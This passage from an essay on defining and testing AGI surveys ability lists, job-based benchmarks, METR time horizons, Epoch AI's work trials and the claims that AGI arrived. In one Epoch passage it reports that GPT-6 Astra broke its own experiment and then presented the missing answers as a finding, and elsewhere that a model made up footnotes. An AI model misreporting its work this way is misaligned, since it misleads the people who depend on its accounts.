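A more basic objection is that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if some people have more of it than others. Nearly all adults know that a dropped bottle breaks, so questions about it would not distinguish between them, and a theory built from such differences can easily overlook common sense. Yet these shared abilities are where a machine is most likely to surprise its users by failing.

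The same score may also mean different things for a person and a machine. Someone who repeats a list of ten digits must hold it in mind, whereas a language model still has the list in its input and can copy it. Before psychologists compare two groups, they require evidence that a test measures the same thing in both, a property called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems human tests, argues that without such evidence researchers cannot interpret a model's score as they would a person's. Morris and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2023.

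*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) offers some evidence on whether the human pattern carries over to language models, treating them as people taking a set of tests. Across eight benchmarks, models that did well on one tended to do well on every other. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. Some of that shared variation comes from progress over time, because newer models are better at everything.

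The factor seems to have weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. The later figure comes from only four models, so Krakauer treats it as provisional.

A strong general factor would show that some models are generally better than others. Their abilities could still be unbalanced, because an ability that every model lacks doesn't affect the factor. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so a factor analysis of the two would have missed their most serious weakness. Testing them on a list of human abilities revealed it, which is a good reason to use such a list.

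Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that a list of abilities has to start with people, because they are the only known example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues say they judge what a system can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. They expect some human categories not to fit machines, and some machine abilities, such as sensing distance by laser, to have no human equivalent.

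The defence works if the list is a set of things to check. For example, testers can fairly ask whether a system can remember yesterday's conversation, however it stores memories. The defence is weaker when testers generalise from a few items to a whole ability, as people once did with chess.

The most useful check would be to test whether the profiles predict what systems can do in practice. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how weaknesses in particular faculties affect performance on real tasks. They recommend that anyone planning to use a system for a job also test it on that job.

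## Testing AI on paid work

Some people would skip the list of abilities and test machines only on jobs. An employer can judge an accountant without a theory of intelligence, and most jobs require several abilities at once. A receptionist, for example, has to deal with callers the manual doesn't mention and know without being told that a fire alarm matters more than a ringing phone. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* replaces the old question of whether an AI can think with the question of whether it can "hold down a job".

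### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with the employment test, which tracks progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal at length. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include convention planner, receptionist, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The last two need a body, so a language model alone could not pass the test.

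Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs. Later he asked only whether machines could take them over, partly because, as MIRI notes, many jobs, such as making buggy whips, disappear for other reasons. The later version separates what a machine can do from what companies choose to do with it, but it is harder to run because someone has to judge how well a machine would do a job it isn't doing.

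Muehlhauser's vocational exams would be one way to judge, but Davis, who helped design the Winograd challenge, warns that tests designed for humans can mislead when machines take them. A driving test, for example, doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a police officer, because every human candidate can.

Automating most jobs would not require general intelligence either, because a company could in principle do it with a thousand separate programs, in effect a very large Kludge AI. Nilsson saw this and argued for building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. His test fits the definition of AGI only if one system does all the jobs.

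### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition leaves a lot undecided, though it sounds more precise than one about reasoning.

A test of whether AI can do "most" paid work has to specify whether that means most jobs, hours or wages. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). If these were the only two occupations, a machine that took over all the software work and none of the writing would have automated 83% of the jobs, which account for about 90% of the wages. Across a whole economy, where many low-paid jobs are physical, the choice of unit could decide whether a system passes.

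"Outperform" could mean doing better work or doing cheaper work. Most of a consultant's customers might switch to a model that writes slightly worse reports at a hundredth of the price. The charter doesn't specify whether that counts as outperforming, or whether the model should be compared with an average consultant or the best one.

The work people are paid for also changes over time. Around 1800 most Americans farmed, and machines now do most of what those farmers did, but nobody considers those machines AGI. If AI makes some kind of work almost free, people will move to work that machines still can't do. A system tested on whatever people are currently paid for might therefore never pass, while one tested on the jobs of 2018 could pass even if most people were still employed.

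Some definitions count only work done on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most experts at most computer-based intellectual tasks. He admits that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even by this narrower standard, he rates Claude Fable 5.2 as only "almost" AGI.

### A job chosen by the judge

If a test uses a published list of jobs, developers can train their systems for those jobs. To avoid this, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test at the start of 2026. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including video calls. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way.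 The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

Ng (2026) argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that the public expects this of AGI, and that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually use a much lower standard. He would be pleased if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype before investors lost patience.

The training period is the best part of the proposal. A system that can't retain what it learned on Monday will struggle by Wednesday, so the test would reveal the gap in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5. But call centre work is only one job, and Ng doesn't say how many different jobs a system must do before it counts as general. A demanding judge and a lenient one could also reach opposite verdicts on the same machine. Having several judges set unrelated jobs would help with both problems,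 but each comparison would take several days of skilled human work.

### From office documents to whole projects

The measurements researchers have actually made are less ambitious. In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in the largest sectors of the American economy. In one task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model takes the role of a police firearms coordinator and writes a report for the chief on buying new duty rifles. Professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's document with one by a human expert, without knowing which is which.

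In the first results, graders rated the output of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% that December, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. These percentages count ties as successes and don't measure how bad the losing documents were. That would matter to an employer, because a consultant who does better work than a rival four times out of five but invents figures the fifth time will lose clients.

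The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, such as a product design, a video game or an animation. Human freelancers had already completed each one for money, so each has a known price and a finished example. A project counts as automated if the result would satisfy a reasonable client. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that a panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the projects from the best agent, Manus, and 0.8% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

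According to Scale AI, Manus would have earned $1,720 out of about $144,000 for the full set of projects. It completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned 1.2% of the money, so the ones it completed paid less than average. Among the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including truncated videos and empty folders.

Models improved much more slowly on this test than on GDPval. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* reported top scores below 5%, even after changes to a set-up that had probably held the first models back. That figure may be out of date, because models improved quickly during 2026.

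The two tests give such different results partly because a GDPval task takes an expert hours, while a freelance project can take days. GDPval's graders also choose the better of two documents, whereas the freelance judges decide whether a client would accept the work. Many freelance projects are also visual, and a system that can't watch the video it makes will deliver a bad one however well it reasons. The low freelance scores are therefore stronger evidence that AI can't replace freelancers than that it lacks general intelligence in the sense of flexible reasoning, just as a robot might fail the coffee test because of clumsy hands rather than poor reasoning.

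### Reading a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%.

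In METR's first report, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it succeeded roughly half the time on tasks that take people about that long. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The model may finish a task of that length in minutes, and the estimate doesn't mean that it can do everything a person does in an afternoon.

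METR also publishes the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and for Opus 4.5 that was only 27 minutes. The two figures fix the curve, an S-shape on a scale where each step doubles the time, and the rest follows:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

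So a manager who needs work to be right four times out of five could give this model half-hour tasks but not half-day ones. The curve is also uncertain, with METR's range for the 50% horizon running from under two hours to more than 20. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, METR estimated 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98. The range was that wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks METR had.

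The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. Epoch AI points out that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks, so a five-hour horizon in software might correspond to three minutes of filling in web forms. Those shorter horizons have been doubling about as fast as the software ones, roughly twice a year. In February, Epoch expected the best models to reach a horizon of about one working day in software by the end of 2026. By December, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

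### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI's staff have also tested models more directly, by giving them tasks from their own jobs and deciding whether they would use the results. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, started in February 2026 with three of his tasks. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of its predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that, after two rounds of feedback and about 40 comments, still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas copied a finished article onto a publishing site, then made up the footnotes.

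The October round was larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got their own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no help.

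In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff marked AI models' work against the requirements they would set for a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a human had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra set the limit on how much the tested models could write so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

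In November Epoch repeated its tests on six models, two of them new. One of the new models was GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that OpenAI had presented as AGI in September. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

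A model can score 82% and still pass no tasks because usable work has to meet nearly all its requirements at once. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts. To succeed half the time, it would have to meet each requirement 97% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a model can improve for a long time without being able to do anyone's job, then take over several tasks in quick succession.

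No model passed any task, but this is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Epoch had earlier removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, so the remaining tasks were ones that models had not yet mastered. They also came from a single small research organisation with demanding editors. Still, these are ordinary duties that Epoch's staff perform regularly, and a system that can do whatever an educated adult can do should manage at least some of them.

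### The same index score, 17 points apart

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. An index can hide differences like this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of earlier versions of both models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra led because of its record 170 in mathematics, but Fable was ahead in software engineering, 167 to 164.

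Other tests of professional work disagree on which model is better. GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model is bad at software engineering. The researchers chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, and they criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Both ways of choosing fields are defensible, but they put different models first.

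Neither choice explains why models do so much better on benchmarks in general than in jobs. One cause is that clients often don't know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027, because the owner must have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. As with the car wash, the agent failed even though it had the relevant fact, since it had just applied this rule to her two dates.

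Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* reports that the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts at its 50 tax assignments. The pass mark is strict, since an attempt must meet 95% of the requirements. Surge AI also sells training data to AI companies, so it benefits when models look as if they need more training.

Mistakes can do more damage in a long project than on a benchmark, where a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next. An early mistake in a project can spoil everything built on it, as Astra's writing limit spoiled its experiment. People make such mistakes too, but they usually catch many of them when they reread their work. A model that rates its own draft above a better one by a person has little basis for revising it. This poor judgment may be the most serious weakness Epoch found, because more time and computing help less when a system can't tell which of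 its attempts is good.

Benchmark builders need tasks they can grade quickly and often, so they favour clean problems with definite answers. Epoch's February article compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight. Developers have a similar need during training, when a computer has to score millions of attempts. Models therefore practise most on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so benchmarks test them where they are strongest. The October results fit this explanation, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement.

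### If it can do the job, why has nobody hired it?

If AI systems could do most paid work, companies would presumably be using them for it. By early 2026, models matched professionals on GDPval, but Epoch AI still described AI's economic effects as muted. Some people conclude that the systems are less capable than their scores suggest.

The usual reply is that companies change slowly, however good a technology is. The economic historian Paul David showed that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and didn't supply half until about 1920. The motors worked, but owners had to redesign buildings that had been laid out around a single steam engine, and many waited until the old equipment wore out. Companies today have to sort out who is liable for an AI's mistakes and what data it may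 see. Cost matters too, and Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

But the comparison with electricity works better for a tool than for AGI. A company doesn't have to rebuild anything to hire a remote worker, who arrives with general abilities and learns the rest from colleagues and old documents. A machine that passed Ng's test could start the same way. Dwarkesh Patel has similarly argued that slow diffusion is a poor excuse for systems that are supposed to be as capable as people. He seems right that most of the delay should shrink as machines become more like employees, but some should remain, because employers can check a person's references, dismiss them, and draw on long experience of how people go wrong.

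Epoch's tests help to separate the two explanations, because its researchers already use AI constantly and don't need persuading. Epoch partly automated basic charts when Fable 5.1 became good enough at them, but kept people on the other tasks because the output wasn't good enough. Even an enthusiastic user gains nothing when fixing a draft takes longer than writing one, as Ho found with his article. For Epoch, at least, the main obstacle to automation was AI's ability.

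Hospitals and banks might be slow to use even a perfect system, so overall adoption is weak evidence about what AI can do. Companies founded since the models appeared would be better evidence because they have no old procedures to protect. If their owners keep hiring people for work that can be done entirely on a computer, even though a model would cost less, the most likely reason is that the model can't yet do it.

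## Claims that AGI has arrived, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

AI researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI, but since 2023 several people have said that it has already arrived. Some argued for this in detail, while others, including the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced it without making a detailed case.

### Sparks in GPT-4

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 150 pages on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

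They argued, roughly, that a system with this capability should cope with new tasks in many fields, including tasks that combine fields. In their view, GPT-4 did so, often about as well as a person, and could therefore reasonably be seen as an early, still incomplete AGI.

The researchers invented unusual tasks so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised the answers. It wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and drew a recognisable unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on them.

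These tasks test transfer and common sense only informally, and Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was subjective. They also reported that GPT-4 made mistakes in simple arithmetic, planned badly when the end of a text had to fit the beginning, and could not learn from experience. The definition they had chosen includes learning from experience, so GPT-4 did not meet it, and they claimed only "sparks" of AGI.

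Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. That is only partly right, because outsiders couldn't repeat Microsoft's experiments or check whether the odd tasks were really new. OpenAI never released the version that Microsoft had tested and did not say what text it had trained on. Microsoft, which ran the experiments, had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

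### The ENIAC comparison

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, claimed without qualification that AGI had arrived, in a Noema magazine essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that generality depends on the range of things a system can do, and that the leading language models were general in several ways that earlier AI systems were not: they could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages, and follow instructions for tasks they hadn't been trained to do.

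The models made many mistakes, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought these no more relevant than the faults of ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and often broke down. Its successors do the same kind of thing vastly better.

Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. This is not true of people, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. But in language models, he says, language and reasoning are not cleanly separated, and a model can use other software for tasks it does poorly.

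Computer scientists define a general-purpose computer exactly, as one that can run any program given enough time and memory. A slow machine can meet that condition as fully as a fast one. Nobody has a similar condition for intelligence, so the ENIAC comparison can't establish that the models of 2023 already had what general intelligence requires and only needed refinement. The essay makes a good case that they had breadth, but a much weaker case that they had flexible reasoning and common sense, because models of that period recommended walking to the car wash to wash a car.

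### Human level without perfection

The most careful case came in February 2026, in a comment for the journal Nature by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) Their argument has three steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. What gives them it is enough breadth and depth of ability across fields such as language, mathematics and practical reasoning. It doesn't take perfection or mastery of every field. Einstein, for example, spoke no Mandarin.
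3. The best language models have at least that much breadth and depth.

If all three steps are true, the models have general intelligence too. As evidence for the third step, Chen and colleagues cited the models' conversation and school exam results, then expert work such as gold-medal results in mathematics competitions. They didn't require revolutionary discoveries, because hardly anyone has made one.

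Much of the comment answers objections:

- *Models only repeat what they have read.* They solve new problems that nobody has published.
- *They have no model of the world.* They can predict that a glass dropped on a tile floor will shatter and a pillow will not.
- *They understand only words.* Developers now train them on images and sound as well.
- *They have no bodies.* Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.
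- *They have no goals of their own.* A system that only answered questions could still be intelligent.
- *They need far more data than a child.* Evolution had already done much of the child's learning.
- *They make things up.* People have false memories and biases too.

These answers work well against critics who demand more of a machine than of a person. But several of them rely on the same argument, that an ability isn't necessary for intelligence if some person lacks it and is still intelligent. This shows that a system could lack any one of these abilities if it had the others, but not that it could lack several at once and still qualify. Stephen Hawking, for example, could barely move, but he could still remember his past work and choose what to work on next.

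In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that Chen and colleagues never seriously define intelligence, so they cannot say how to detect it, and that their evidence amounts to a "stale appeal to the Turing test". In his view, that test shows only what would lead people to judge a machine intelligent, not what would make it intelligent, so a clever simulation could pass. The statistician William Briggs (2026) quotes the central passage of Feser's piece in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*.

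Feser is right that behaviour can mislead, as ELIZA's did. But his objection would hold whatever a machine did, so it isn't about ability. The philosopher John Searle used to point out that nobody gets wet in a simulated rainstorm. A simulated addition, however, gives a real sum, and Lean would accept a correct proof from any source. A simulation that never failed would count as AGI if the term means being able to reason across fields, but no benchmark can show that AGI has arrived if the term means having a mind.

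Briggs also criticized the venture capital firm Sequoia, which had announced a few weeks earlier that AGI had arrived. Sequoia defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and described an AI agent that searched for a job candidate for 31 minutes, changing course when it hit dead ends. Briggs replied that even a line fitted to a set of points gives an answer for a value outside the set, and nobody calls that intelligent. His example shows that handling something new is not enough for intelligence, but it has little bearing on an agent that notices its own failures and tries something else.

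To his credit, Briggs also said he would be impressed if a model came up with complex numbers or calculus after training on mathematics no more advanced than school algebra, with no further input. One of his readers pointed out that most school algebra books already define complex numbers, so cheating would be easy. A bigger problem is that mathematicians took centuries to work these ideas out and almost nobody could do it alone, so a machine could fail this test and still be as intelligent as nearly everyone.

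### What Brockman said about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

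Brockman stopped short of formally declaring that AGI had arrived. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was making such a declaration, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI had good reason to use.

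Brockman was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said it might have been the previous model, Astra, or the next one, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the most intelligent in the world and lists its scores, but doesn't call it AGI. Headlines still attributed Brockman's words to OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while also saying it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

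Brockman's best argument is that Astra is now good enough at using computers to work with any program. He told Stratechery that since 2015 OpenAI had imagined an AI that worked through a screen, keyboard and mouse, because such a system could attempt anything people do on a computer. Earlier models needed a special connection to each program, which many programs don't offer.

This argument, like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, is about breadth, and the published scores support it only moderately. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also much faster, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with 75. But it still fails or only partly completes a good part of these tasks, so it can attempt a wider range of tasks than it can complete.

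OpenAI's own table also makes it hard to see why AGI should have arrived with Astra in particular. Astra scores 61.2 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks, while Sol scores 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general ability should say the same of the other two. The case for Astra as a turning point depends on the few tests where its score jumped, above all the ARC-AGI-3 games.

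### "AGI has arrived"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI, and added that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to follow. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe chief had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI" the day before.

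Both men had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and it earns money on every processor OpenAI buys. Crusoe was raising about $3 billion from investors. Fortune (2026) reports that one admirer called Huang the "most credible referee", while Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. The Next Web points out that these interests don't make the claim false.

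A bigger problem for Huang's claim about Astra is that he had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he was using a definition the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered him. If he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra in September. He must have meant something different by AGI the second time, but he didn't say what.

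Hours before Huang's post, OpenAI had published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. He and Huang were reacting to the same model, but Pachocki's argument did not depend on whether it was called AGI.

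### Comparing Astra with the old tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the field's long-standing research conference, published its comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. (The Next Web thought that Brockman had relied on an OpenAI phrase, "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans that meant, and smarter at what.)

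Besides the Turing, coffee, student and employment tests, the society's long list includes the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a machine must solve unfamiliar problems with whatever is in the room. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test in the spirit of Legg and Hutter that generates new interactive environments and suits both fast and slow agents. Other tests on the list cover Atari games, robots, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery.

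The society found plenty of results for Astra on reasoning, software, science and office work, but nobody had directly evaluated it on other dimensions that researchers have proposed. It also found no Lovelace test results for Astra and could cite only earlier GPT models. The lack of a Turing test result hardly matters, since older models have passed and few people still regard it as a test of intelligence. It is much more important that there is no evidence on how Astra would cope with months of university study, because earlier models were weakest at long-term learning.

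Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The society also pointed out that a stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had only turned it into a form that a computer could check, which people often overlooked that autumn. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra is AGI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't either, because it came from Anthropic's model. If the definition requires one system to have all the abilities, the achievements of several systems can't be added together to meet it.

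### Four sceptics and their reasons

Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions" and was an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". On launch day Marcus called Astra itself impressive and apparently a genuine advance, but he expected it to do best where a computer can check the answers. He also complained that enthusiasts had got to try it early while sceptics had not. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage.

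Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age he was sure people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. He thought ARC-AGI-3 measured only one part of intelligence and that there would probably never be a single test of general intelligence. He agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but said it mattered to OpenAI, which needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time.

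Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is a strange reason to deny that a machine has reached human level, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would have reached it. The lack of a creative spark is a more serious objection. The autumn's proofs weaken it as a claim about AI in general, but don't refute it for Astra.

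Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. The system he described to Musser would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, so while Bach may be right about ideal intelligence, his system would be well past AGI in the sense of a machine with the range of a person.

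Both sides could cite later results from GPT-6.2 Astra, which got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but did not meet Epoch AI's employee standard on any task.

### Taking the word away

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing whether people are arguing about facts or about a word by forbidding the word and seeing what they still disagree about.

Walsh and Brockman might still disagree if neither used the word "AGI". Walsh predicts that Astra will fail at things most eight-year-olds can do, and anyone could test this by giving Astra and some children the same tasks. Marcus doubts whether Astra's skills hold up outside tidy games, which is also a factual question, and Epoch's tests are relevant to it. But Bach and Agüera y Arcas would have little left to argue about. Both know that language models are trained on enormous amounts of text and can then discuss almost anything, and they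 disagree about which of these facts matters more.

Huang's announcement loses the most when the word "AGI" is removed. The only claims left are that OpenAI trained a model on many Nvidia chips and will soon have more of them. A poll could still test Brockman's prediction that a model will soon cross most people's threshold for AGI, because it is a claim about how people will use the word.

Aguilera Briones, a business researcher in Mexico, has tried to clarify the part of the argument that is about what "AGI" means. He grouped definitions by what they count as achieving AGI, then asked which would support a typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Some of his evidence, which dates from 2024 and 2025, is already out of date.

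| What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the 2024–25 evidence | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on cognitive tasks | AGI | Higher scores on many tests |
| Place on a scale such as Levels of AGI | Not AGI | Still no agreed list of tasks |
| Profile of human abilities | Not AGI | Better workarounds for poor memory |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not AGI | Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
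| Replacing people in paid work | Undecided | No model met Epoch AI's employee standard in November |
| None, because the term is no use | No answer | No change |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and applied them himself, and says others still need to repeat the exercise. But the main result, that the same systems were AGI under one definition and not under three others, doesn't depend on fine judgement.

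He uses an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie to explain why the argument persists. In 1956 Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, over which competent people keep disagreeing without being confused. Calling something a work of art both describes and praises it, and people rank the several possible grounds for that praise differently. New cases keep changing the argument, and each side knows that others use the word in another way.

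"Intelligence" meets many of Gallie's conditions, since calling something intelligent is praise, the concept has many parts, and people reconsider it with each new machine. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it meets all of them, in particular the condition that the parties accept a common example. Human beings seem to be such an example, since Chen and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues and Walsh all measure machines against people. But a person combines breadth, memory, common sense and the ability to learn from little data, so agreeing on the example doesn't settle which of these a machine could lack and still count as intelligent.

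Aguilera Briones predicts from the partial fit that evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute by itself. That seems right, but evidence has already changed the verdict on learning efficiency a lot in a year. If models did all paid work and learned on the job, as Ng's test requires, most of the definitions in the table would agree, and the dispute would be much less interesting, even if a few philosophers continued it. Gallie's idea fits the present better, because abilities are now so uneven that the answer depends on the definition chosen.

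### Who moved the threshold?

Forrester accuses independent critics of raising the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence, and gives Marcus as its example. Marcus helped write the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published, then judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet, some of which few people could do.

Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, nearly a year before the Hendrycks definition and almost two years before Astra, so the dates don't support the charge that Marcus switched to something harder. The definition also gives Forrester little support, because GPT-5 fell far short of it. The other half of the complaint is fairer, because if some of the tasks are beyond nearly everyone, a system could fail them and still be as general as a person.

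The consultancy Forrester says that Astra meets the AGI criteria it published in August 2025. Forrester deserves credit for setting the criteria in advance. But its lowest stage, "competent AGI", only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a low standard for a system that is supposed to be general.
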